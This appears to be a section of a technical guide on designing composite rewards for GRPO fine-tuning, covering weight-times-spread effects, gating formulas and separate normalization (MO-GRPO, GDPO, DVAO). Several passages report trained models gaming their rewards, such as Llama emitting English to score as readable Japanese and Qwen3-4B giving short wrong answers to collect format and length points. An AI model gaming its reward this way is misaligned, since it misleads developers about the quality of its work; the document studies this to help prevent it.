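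**Resampling** works with any host because it only changes the data. Including a document twice produces two groups, and both contribute to the update. In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find sentences that met legal reporting rules. For one rule, the correct answer was "no" for 99.14 percent of the sentences, and a model that always answered "no" would find none of the relevant ones. They randomly removed examples of the common class before training with GRPO, and the final model had an F1 of 0.69 on that rule.

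Balancing is harder with several sparse fields, because a document that has one optional value usually lacks the others. In the ten-field example, if the fields are independent, 53 percent of documents have no optional values. Dropping those documents raises the share with any given optional field filled in from 10 to 21 percent, and this raises the limit on false entries to 19 percent.

Training on too many documents that have a value in the field can reward a policy that often enters false values. If a developer selects documents so that the field has a value half the time, looking for a value scores better than leaving the field empty at any false-entry rate below 70 percent. A policy with a rate of 40 percent would then score 0.65 on that field in training, compared with 0.50 for leaving it empty. On ordinary documents, where the field is empty 90 percent of the time, the same policy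 would score 0.61, while always leaving the field empty would score 0.90. It is therefore sensible to keep plenty of documents with a blank field in the training set and to validate on the natural mix of documents.

A balanced training set can still give an unbalanced signal, because groups with equal scores drop out and may come mostly from one class. Zhou, Chen and colleagues blame this for policies that swung between overpredicting one class and overpredicting another. They fixed it by sampling extra documents from each class and keeping only groups with mixed scores, and training then reached peak performance three to five times faster. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from removing pages with low advantages when training a document-transcription model, so this kind of filtering may not help everywhere.

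### Detecting base-rate guessing

Ordinary accuracy can rank a constant guess above a useful model. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that looks for signs of pain in the faces of sheep. The model classified 80.1 percent of facial regions correctly, while always guessing the normal state for each region was correct 86.9 percent of the time. But when recall was averaged with equal weight for each state, the model scored 0.563 and the constant guess scored 0.429, because the model found some of the signs of pain and the constant guess always missed them.

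*Balanced accuracy* works the same way for two classes. It averages the accuracy on each class, so any constant answer scores 50 percent, as *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) notes. For an optional field, the two classes are documents with a value and documents without one. In the ten-field example, a policy that finds 70 percent of the values and fills in 10 percent of the fields that should be blank has a balanced accuracy of (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 80 percent. If training then teaches it to always leave the field empty, its balanced accuracy falls to 50 percent while the reward goes up.

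## Why a weighted sum pulls training toward its easiest term

Per-field credit adds up many scores of the same kind. Developers also add up scores of different kinds, called *terms*, to make a *composite reward*. For example, a correct answer might earn 70 percent of the reward and the right format 30 percent.

Under GRPO, training favors the term whose weighted score varies most among rollouts for the same prompt, so the policy doesn't necessarily learn the term with the largest weight first. Early in training, the favored term is usually one the policy already satisfies some of the time. The policy may or may not learn the harder terms later.

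### Weight times spread

The argument has three premises:

- GRPO responds only to differences in score within a group.
- A term's share in those differences depends on its weight multiplied by its spread, meaning the standard deviation of its scores within the group.
- Early in training, rollouts differ on easy terms but hardly differ on hard ones, because nearly all of them fail the hard ones.

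Spread also matters in algorithms other than GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that a prompt's expected update is close to zero when the rewards for the model's outputs hardly vary, including under PPO, which predates GRPO. GRPO's division by s enlarges small differences in the total reward, but it scales every term's contribution by the same factor, so a term with little spread still contributes little compared with the others.

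For a pass/fail term with success rate p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). It peaks at 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time, and it is only 0.14 at a success rate of 2 percent. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and a success rate of 2 percent, while format has a weight of 0.3 and a success rate of 50 percent. The weighted spreads are

correctness: 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098

format: 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15

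If the two terms are independent, their variances add, and the total reward has a spread of √(0.098² + 0.15²) = 0.179. The advantage then correlates at 0.098 / 0.179 = 0.55 with correctness and 0.15 / 0.179 = 0.84 with format. Squaring these correlations shows that correctness accounts for 30 percent of the reward's variance and format for 70 percent, the reverse of the split the developer asked for.

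These correlations assume very large groups. With groups of eight, 0.98⁸ = 85 percent of groups contain no correct rollout, and in those groups only format affects the advantages. If half the rollouts have the right format, they get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. As with the field weights in the previous section, cutting the weight on format from 0.3 to 0.03 would not change these advantages. This is consistent with what *GDPO* (2026) observes, that models often maximize a much easier term whatever its weight.

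The policy gets a strong push toward correct answers only in the other 15 percent of groups. If four of the eight rollouts have the right format and one of those is also correct, the correct one gets +2.38, the other three well-formatted ones get +0.20, and the rest get −0.74.

A weighted sum can pull training toward format even when the average success rate is decent. A policy that answers 40 percent of all prompts correctly may be right almost every time on some and almost never on others, and on the hard ones only the format score varies between samples. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses a different derivation to reach a similar result, that a policy given separate credit for format tends to game the reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format. Training also favors some prompts over others when the reward has only one term. According to *Don't Let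 Gains FADE* (2026), GRPO concentrates on prompts with a success rate near one half, so on a mostly hard dataset the easier prompts improve faster.

### The MO-GRPO theorem

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version that also covers terms that aren't independent. Let σᵢ be the spread of term i after weighting, σ the spread of the total reward, and Xᵢ the sum of term i's covariances with the other terms. For an infinitely large group,

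correlation of term i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

The formula follows from the covariance of term i with the total reward, which is the term's variance plus its covariances with the other terms, σᵢ² + Xᵢ. The advantage is the total reward minus its mean, divided by σ, so its covariance with term i is (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / σ. Since the advantage has a standard deviation of 1, dividing by σᵢ gives the correlation. With independent terms, Xᵢ is 0 and the formula reduces to σᵢ / σ, which gave the 0.55 and 0.84 above.

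The covariances matter because they can make the result negative. For two terms with a correlation of c between them, the one with less spread has a negative correlation with the advantage if

c < −(smaller spread / larger spread)

If one term has three times the spread of the other and their correlation is below −0.33, training under the idealized update from the first section lowers the average score on the term with less spread. If the terms are independent, that term improves slowly, and if they are positively correlated, improving either one helps raise the other.

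Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO (multi-objective GRPO), which standardizes each term separately within the group and then adds the results. If the K terms are independent, each has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K, or 0.71 for two terms.

They first compared MO-GRPO with GRPO on a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among 50 options and gets a random reward each time. The reward had three terms, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest term from the middle one. GRPO learned the two quieter terms slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

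This test supports the argument about easy terms less than it seems to, because the same option was best on average on all three terms. No term was easier, and none pulled toward a different choice. The noise in the total had a standard deviation of about 9, while the options' true values differed by about 3. The test shows that one noisy term can hide useful differences in the others, which is a separate problem that spread can cause.

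### Readable translations in the wrong language

The translation test comes closer to what developers do. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese, adding a BLEURT score for accuracy to a readability score. Readability varied more. On the Japanese test texts, the spread of Llama's readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its BLEURT scores, depending on the kind of text. (This is the spread across texts, which may differ from the spread within a group.)

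GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training, so 50 percent means no change. In the table, higher readability scores mean easier text for both languages.

| Model and target language | BLEURT, before and after GRPO | Readability, before and after GRPO | GRPO win rate | MO-GRPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.70, 0.86 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
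| Qwen, Japanese | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.74 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.90 | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 0.73, 0.71 | 2.73, 3.20 | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.69, 0.62 | 2.44, 2.98 | 33.2% | 71.7% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT every time, as the theorem predicts for conflicting terms. Only the Llama models clearly got worse overall. With Sarashina and Qwen, the judge still preferred the GRPO translations to the originals, though only slightly for Qwen. The task was to produce readable text, so losing a little accuracy to gain readability can be reasonable.

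Llama exploited a loophole in the Japanese readability score, which penalizes difficult Japanese words and therefore doesn't penalize English text. One of its "Japanese" translations was a simplified version of the English source. It scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, for a total of 1.56. The MO-GRPO model translated the same passage into Japanese and scored 0.40 and 0.69, for a total of 1.09. The difference in spread between the two scores explains why training moved so quickly toward readability, but a longer run wouldn't have corrected the problem, because the sum also ranks the wrong output first.

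The same thing happened in Chinese, where the share of Llama's outputs in another language rose from 14.7 to 68.7 percent. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for using another language to the readability term, the share fell to 1.2 percent and ordinary GRPO won 71.5 percent of comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0. Readability still varied more than BLEURT. A dominant term therefore does damage when the policy can raise it by making the rest of the output worse, not simply because it dominates.

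The best evidence that spread contributed is that BLEURT didn't fall in any of the five cases with MO-GRPO, which used the same models and scores without the penalty. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops GRPO's division by s, leaves the correlations unchanged, and Llama's win rates with it were also below 50 percent. Larger groups didn't help either. When Ichihara and colleagues raised the group size for Sarashina from two to six, readability after training rose from 0.77 to 0.87, but BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

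Of two larger models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained readability with no loss of BLEURT, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 0.02 BLEURT. None of these experiments included human ratings.

### Learning a term first is not gaming it

A policy that learns format in the first hour of training and correctness over the next ten is not gaming the reward, because gaming requires that quality fails to rise. Format can also be part of quality, since a program can't use an answer it can't parse. Even when format has no value of its own, a policy may learn it first because it is easier than correctness.

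Training will probably move on from format once nearly every rollout gets it right, because format scores then vary little between rollouts. The table continues the earlier example, with the same weights and independent terms.

| Right format | Correct | Correlation of advantage with format | Correlation of advantage with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 2% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
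| 99% | 2% | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.97 |

Even if correctness hasn't improved, the two terms have equal influence once about 88 percent of rollouts have the right format, and correctness has more influence after that.

Training on correctness alone also seems to begin with format. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compared a policy rewarded only for the format of its mathematical answers with one rewarded for correct answers. For about 15 steps, the two improved on the benchmarks at nearly the same rate. The format-only policy then plateaued, with little change by step 100. An early rise in format is therefore normal, but correctness should keep rising after it.

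The term a policy learns first may also be the more important one. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call software tools, using a reward that added a correctness score from −3 to 3 to a format score of 0 or 1. Correctness has six times the range, so its scores can vary much more, and the policy learned it first. The correctness score leveled off after 25 to 30 steps. The format score stayed near zero during that time, then rose and leveled off much later, so neither term prevented the policy from learning the other.

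A model can improve a lot overall even when training keeps favoring the easy terms. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with several instructions each and gave one point for every instruction it followed. The model improved most consistently on easy instructions and hardly improved on some that it had rarely followed. Yet its score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, rose from 23.1 to 41.1. *Focal Reward* (2026) warns that a high total can hide severe weaknesses on single criteria, which matters to a developer who needs the model to follow one particular rare instruction.

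The table of correlations assumes pass/fail terms, which stop varying when every rollout passes, but text-similarity scores keep varying slightly. He et al. give an example with a group of four rollouts. One term is almost fully learned, with scores near 1.0 that differ randomly by up to 0.03. On the other term, only one rollout has begun to succeed, with a score of 0.04. That rollout happens to be 0.03 below average on the learned term, which cancels its lead on the other, so its advantage is 0. Another rollout that was just lucky on the learned term gets an advantage of +1.63. A graded easy term can therefore keep interfering with learning on other terms after the policy has nothing more to learn from it.

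### When the terms conflict

The early preference is most likely to last when satisfying the easy term makes satisfying the hard one less likely. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,000 mathematics problems, using an equally weighted sum of accuracy, format and length scores, each from 0 to 1. The length score was 1 up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where the system cut the answer off.

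Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward of Qwen3-4B rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while its accuracy fell from 25.8 to 9.0 percent. The model had switched to short, correctly formatted answers that were usually wrong. By the end of training, its average accuracy on three mathematics tests had fallen from 55.9 to 37.5 percent, and on the hardest, AIME, from 26.0 to 6.8 percent.

Yuan and colleagues stress that each term was reasonable by itself. The trouble came from combining them under a token limit. A hard problem needs long reasoning, and an answer that reaches the limit loses the points for format and length, and usually for accuracy too.

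Suppose a long attempt is right 80 percent of the time if it finishes within 2,800 tokens and earns nothing if it doesn't, while a short attempt always finishes but is right only 10 percent of the time. If f is the share of long attempts that finish, long attempts score higher on average when

accuracy alone: 0.8f > 0.1, so f must exceed 12.5 percent

all three terms: 2.8f > 2.1, so f must exceed 75 percent

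A policy that finishes half its long attempts would therefore earn more by reasoning at length under the accuracy reward, but more by skipping the reasoning under the sum. Correct long answers still earn the highest reward, but the risk of losing two easy points outweighs the extra reward.

The same sum didn't always do harm. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model, improved its average accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9 percent while its format score rose from 19.9 to 97.8. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with PPO instead of GRPO, its accuracy ended at 54.3 percent, only slightly below where it started. These are single runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

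The data can also affect whether terms conflict. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for correct answers and for citations that supported what it wrote. On a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, correctness rose from 45.8 to 60.0 and the citation score from 54.7 to 90.3. On questions that called for longer explanations, the citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7, but correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one response from these experiments, the model cited a document containing the name the question asked for, but it described a government department at length and never gave the name.

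All three terms rose together when they were a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are highly correlated. The theorem predicts this for positive covariances, although the same reward model produced both the training reward and the final scores.

### When the policy stops producing the alternative

Even when reward terms don't conflict, the policy can get stuck if learning the easy one makes its outputs less varied. Suppose the policy learns the format by settling on one kind of short answer, and the share of correct rollouts drops from 2 to 0.2 percent. The share of eight-rollout groups with at least one correct answer then falls from 15 to 1.6 percent. Format no longer competes with correctness, but GRPO has almost no correct answers left to reinforce.

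*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of variety mainly to tokens with positive advantages. In the running example, most positive advantages come from the format term at first. The paper also found that models can keep improving without losing variety, so the loss is a risk early in training but isn't inevitable.

Shang and colleagues tested a reward with two terms. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that all had the same two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and added 0.5 to the reward for each constraint that an output met. With some pairs of constraints, the policy initially met one much more often than the other, and it learned only the one it had met more often. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 96 rollouts per prompt, so a very short run or small groups can't explain this result. When the starting rates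 were similar, the policy usually learned both.

When only outputs that met both constraints earned reward, the policy learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. With half credit, the policy quickly learned both constraints in some pairs with very unequal starting rates, including some where the all-or-nothing reward failed. So unequal difficulty is a warning sign, but it doesn't predict the outcome by itself.

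Their theory suggests that it also matters how closely a fully correct answer resembles a half-correct one. In a simplified policy, each output has a list of features, and raising the probability of one output also raises that of outputs with similar features. If the two answers have similar features, learning the easy term can lead on to the hard one. If their features point in opposite directions, the policy takes longer to reach the correct answer and may never do so. A neatly formatted derivation with an arithmetic slip is probably a useful step toward a correct one, but a formatted guess without reasoning probably isn't.

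### Short runs and long ones

A developer who stops training when the reward first levels off may get a policy that has learned only the easy term. In the tool-calling experiment, stopping at step 30 would have produced good tool calls in the wrong format. This would be visible in charts of the individual terms but might not be in a chart of the total reward.

More training time helps only if the hard term is still improving. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a search agent, a model that looks things up before answering, on a weighted sum of five terms. The agent earned points for matching the correct answer and for relying on the passages it found, and lost points for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed ones. At around step 500, it gave exactly the right answer to 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50,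 but accuracy had fallen to 19.9 percent.

By then, the agent was making about one search per question. That kept the penalties low, but it would have made it harder to answer questions that need several searches. The agent's outputs later became so long that the system cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, and the collapse returned.

The extra terms also had some benefit. When Verma trained the agent on correctness alone, it searched far too often and the run collapsed by about step 600. These runs were small and came from one practitioner, but they are a counterexample to the idea that a policy will always turn to the hard term once it has learned the easy ones.

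### When the hard term never appears

If no rollout succeeds at the hard term, its spread is zero and no weight can give it any influence. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a case close to this in *DECOMPOSER*. They trained Qwen3-8B to turn a piece of music into a program that plays it, written in Strudel, a little-used programming language. The reward had one term for reproducing the notes, one for readable code, and a penalty for programs that failed to run.

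The untrained model's programs ran less than 20 percent of the time and reproduced almost none of the music. Reinforcement learning from that starting point settled on programs that were short lists of notes, which ran but missed nearly everything in the piece, and the reward leveled off early. When the researchers first gave the model supervised training on about 10,000 examples, reinforcement learning raised the score for reproducing the notes from 0.46 to 0.73 on one test set.

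Kim and colleagues standardized the terms separately, so a large weighted spread on the easy term can't fully explain the result. The policy had too few good programs to learn from. *SMOPD* (2026) argues more generally that sparse rewards may vary too little within groups to affect the policy, even after separate normalization.

Rarity also accounts for part of the bias in the experiment with several instructions per prompt. Zhang and colleagues first gave the model supervised training on 900 successful responses to prompts with instructions it usually failed. They then ran reinforcement learning with the same reward as before, one point per instruction. The IFBench score rose from 41.1 to 43.1 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 42.4 to 48.4 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

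## Whether new weights, gates or separate normalization help

When an easy term dominates a composite reward, developers can lower its weight, grant it only for outputs that also satisfy the hard term, or rescale each term before adding them. *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, reports tests of all three methods on one model, which makes them easier to compare.

The Nvidia team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. One reward term gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, 55.4 percent of the model's answers to the hard AIME problems were correct, and 85.6 percent exceeded the length limit.

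The table shows AIME accuracy after training, followed by the share of answers over the length limit. The gated versions gave the length reward only if the answer was correct. GDPO, the paper's own method, rescales each reward term separately.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
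| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

### Lower weights

Without a gate, halving the weight on length hardly changed the share of answers that exceeded the length limit. That share rose clearly only when the weight fell to 0.25, and even then it stayed below 5 percent.

The length figures support the paper's view that changing the weights does little when one reward is much easier to earn than another. But GRPO's accuracy rose with each cut in the weight, by 3.1 points in total. That rise may be chance, since AIME has only 30 problems a year and these appear to be single runs, but it's too early to call the weights useless.

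GRPO explains part of the weak effect. As in the previous section's example, the easy term's weight cancels out when every answer in a group is wrong. In groups with both right and wrong answers, equal weights give a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. Any weight below 1 on the easy term ranks the correct answer higher, and lowering the weight further doesn't change the order.

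The range of a term's scores also acts as a weight, and developers can get it wrong. Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, trained a half-billion-parameter model to accept or reject job applicants. The decision made up 40 percent of the reward, and terms for the applicant's score, skills and experience made up 20 percent each. In early runs with harsh penalties, the model became far too negative about applicants, although Jain and colleagues had expected a reward with several parts to be hard to game.

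The final decision term shows how penalties can do this. It pays 2 for accepting a qualified applicant and 0 for rejecting an unqualified one, and it takes off 1 for a wrong acceptance and 2 for a wrong rejection. If an applicant is qualified with probability p, the expected scores are

accepting: 2p − (1 − p)

rejecting: −2p

Accepting has a higher expected reward than rejecting if p is above 20 percent. If a wrong acceptance lost 8 points instead of 1, p would have to be above 67 percent, and a policy would earn more by rejecting most doubtful applicants than by accepting them.

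Jain and colleagues fixed the problem with milder penalties, a very low learning rate, a single pass over the data and a penalty for moving far from the supervised model. They don't separate the effects of these changes. The final model judged 91.4 percent of 104 test applicants correctly, up from 89.4 percent before reinforcement learning. The difference was two unqualified applicants whom the earlier model had accepted. By the paper's figures, the number of qualified applicants rejected stayed at nine, although the reward penalized that error most. All the resumes were computer-generated.

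### Gates

A gate changes which outputs training favors. Here is a group of four answers, with equal weights on correctness and length:

| Answer | Sum | Advantage | Gated sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Correct and short | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |

The gate makes a bigger difference on problems where every attempt in the group fails. The plain sum trains the policy to produce shorter failed attempts. With the gate, all the scores are 0, so the policy doesn't change.

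In the Nvidia experiment with equal weights, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent under GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO. Many more answers also exceeded the length limit, since a wrong answer no longer loses reward for being long. Averaged over all five mathematics tests, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.8 to 70.4 percent but left GRPO's unchanged at 68.3 percent.

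For GRPO, the gate wasn't obviously better than cutting the weight on length to 0.25. Both scored 53.3 percent on AIME, but 29.2 percent of answers were too long with the gate, compared with only 4.9 percent with the lower weight. The better argument for gates is that, across all 16 runs, seven of the eight with a gate beat the untrained model's 55.4 percent on AIME, while all eight without one scored below it.

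Changing the weights also had more effect once the gate was in place. Under GRPO, each reduction in the length weight led to clearly more answers exceeding the length limit, which gives the developer some control over the trade-off.

A gate also stopped the gaming in a search agent that Verma trained on a weighted sum. The agent had learned to game its behavior terms, so he made those terms count only when the answer was correct. He recommends gating such terms instead of adjusting their weights. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that correctness collapsed while a term for short answers rose toward its maximum, across several models, tasks and ways of combining the terms. The paper attributes this to combinations that give no term priority over the others. A gate is a simple way to give one term priority.

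### Writing a gate in a formula field

OpenAI's example with a name and an email address shows how little a developer has to change. The average, `(name + email) / 2`, still pays for an output with the wrong email. This formula doesn't:

`email * (0.5 + 0.5 * name)`

| Output | Name score | Email score | Average | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exact | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Email right, name misspelled | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
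| Email right, name wrong | 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Email wrong, name exact | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same reward whenever the email is right, and the average never ranks a wrong email above a right one. The gate still changes the advantages. In a group made up of the third and fourth outputs in the table and two copies of the last, the average gives the exact name with the wrong email an advantage of +0.77, so training makes that output more likely. The gated formula gives it −0.58, and training makes only the output with the right email more likely.

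`floor` can turn a graded gating score into a threshold. For example, `floor(name + 0.1)` is 1 when the name scores at least 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A developer who wants the 0.9 in OpenAI's example to work as a cutoff can multiply by this expression.

A plain product, `name * email`, is a stricter gate, because an output with the right email and a name score of 0.2 earns only 0.2. The minimum, `min(name, email)`, gives the same result here, since the email score is always 0 or 1. The formulas differ when both terms are graded:

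| Two scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The average is higher for the lopsided output, the minimum is higher for the balanced one, and the product is the same for both. Improving the stronger term doesn't raise the minimum, so training concentrates on the weaker one.

Weights have no effect in a product reward, because doubling one factor doubles every score in the group and GRPO's normalization divides out the factor of two. To give a graded term more influence, a developer has to raise it to a power, as in `accuracy^2 * style`. Negative scores are a problem because two of them multiply to a positive reward.

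*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared multiplying two scores with adding them. One score came from a correctness check and the other from a discriminator, a model that judges whether an output looks like a human demonstration. On a coding task called Countdown, policies easily learned to cheat the correctness check, but the discriminator detected this. A cheating solution still earned a positive reward when the scores were added, but its reward fell to zero when they were multiplied. On a bug-fixing task, the two formulas did about equally well.

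Not every host offers this choice. Seekr documents only weighted sums.

### When the gate stays shut

A gate removes the partial credit that lets a weak policy start learning. If no rollout in a group has the right email, the gated formula gives every output 0, while the average still teaches the policy to copy the name.

Verma makes the same point about his own gate. It worked because he measured correctness by F1, which gives partial credit, so enough rollouts passed. If nearly every rollout scores zero, he recommends starting with supervised training, giving more partial credit, or using easier prompts at first.

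Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained small models on science questions using either the sum or the product of correctness and format as the reward. On GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B used the right format 38 percent of the time when trained on the product and 77 percent when trained on the sum. On easier questions, both were above 98 percent. The gap on GPQA may arise because the product gives no reward for format when the answer is wrong. This loss of signal doesn't always matter in practice. The product did better than the sum with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, and on tool calling it raised correct format from 64 to 88 percent.

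A developer can also leave the gate slightly open:

`0.9 * email * (0.5 + 0.5 * name) + 0.1 * name`

In a group with no right email, only the last part of the reward varies, and GRPO scales it up to full-sized advantages, so the policy still learns the name. In the four-output group above, the output with the right email gets +1.71 and the one with the exact name but the wrong email gets −0.33, so the reward still favors the right email. This design makes sense only if the easy term is worth rewarding by itself. If that term were answer length instead of the name, the reward would again push the policy toward short wrong answers.

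A gate also repeats the errors of the score that controls it. If the gate requires a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.8, the aspirin answer without "not" passes with 0.93, and the correct paraphrase fails with 0.125.

### Normalizing each term separately

Like MO-GRPO, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) standardizes each reward term within the group, applies any weights to the standardized scores, and adds them up. It then standardizes the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that using more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

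The paper's main example has two rollouts and two pass/fail terms. If the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives them −1 and +1 again, although the better rollout now passes both terms. GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case but −2 and +2 in the second, because each term contributes its own advantage. (The paper prints 0.71 and 1.41, since it uses a slightly different standard deviation.)

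The paper overstates this in one example, where three rollouts each pass exactly one term, two of them the first and one the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three rollouts zero advantage, as GRPO does, because each rollout's standardized score on one term is the negative of its score on the other. The paper says GDPO's advantages are non-zero here.

The more useful change may be that the reward weights keep their effect under GDPO. Suppose the previous section's example has weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on format. In groups without a correct answer, GRPO cancels the weight on format, but GDPO multiplies the format advantages by 0.3 before the final rescaling. If each remaining group has one correct answer, also in the right format, GDPO raises that answer's advantage from +2.38 to about +5 and shrinks the advantages in groups without a correct answer from 1 to about 0.7.

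Separate normalization didn't stop the easy term from coming first. When the Nvidia team trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both methods reached the full length score within about 100 steps, and correctness fell in the meantime. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness, while GRPO's correctness began to decline after about 400 steps. On AIME, neither method got back to the untrained model's accuracy:

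| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

These losses bought much shorter answers, so they aren't necessarily a bad trade.

On tool calling, averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. Without the division by the standard deviation, which some developers now leave out, GRPO reached nearly the same accuracy, 29.3 percent, but correct formatting fell from 4.7 percent before training to 0 percent.

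The paper attributes this to instability. Differences in scale probably contributed, because correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. Suppose one group of four rollouts differs only in format, with one scoring 1 and the rest 0, and another differs only in correctness, with two good tool calls scoring 3 and two bad ones scoring −3. With division by the group's standard deviation, the well-formatted rollout gets +1.73 and each good tool call gets +1. Without it, they get +0.75 and +3, so the second group has far more influence on the update.

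However, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards hardly vary. Because GDPO applies the division to every term, a nearly learned term with tiny random differences gets as much influence as a term that still matters.

Separate normalization also needs access to the training loop, because a hosted grader returns one number for each output. Developers who run their own training can turn it on with the `normalize_then_sum` setting in TRL, a free library, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows.

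### Methods that followed GDPO

Several papers from 2026 criticize GDPO and propose something else. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, object that its weights are fixed and that it treats each term in isolation, ignoring whether the terms agree. Their method gives more weight to terms with more spread in the group. With wₖ for the weight of term k, mₖ for its mean and σₖ for its standard deviation, the advantage is

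DVAO advantage = Σ wₖ(rₖ − mₖ) / Σ wₖσₖ

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO, so within a group it keeps GRPO's balance between the terms, including the tilt toward terms with high spread that GDPO was meant to remove. Only the size of the update differs. GRPO divides by the spread of the total, which is small when terms conflict, so advantages in those groups are larger. DVAO's denominator doesn't shrink in this way. For two terms with equal weighted spread and a correlation of −0.5, DVAO's advantages are half of GRPO's.

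Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models for accuracy and short answers. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Method | 4B, accuracy | 4B, within limit | 8B, accuracy | 8B, within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| GRPO, weighted sum | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Separate normalization without the batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
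| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

DVAO did best among the methods that rewarded both, though a plain sum scored within about 3 points of it on the smaller model and 1 point on the larger. GDPO's collapse is hard to interpret. Separate normalization worked fine without the batch step, so that step, or the way Jiang and colleagues set it up, seems to have caused the collapse. But Nvidia's team had found that runs without this step sometimes failed.

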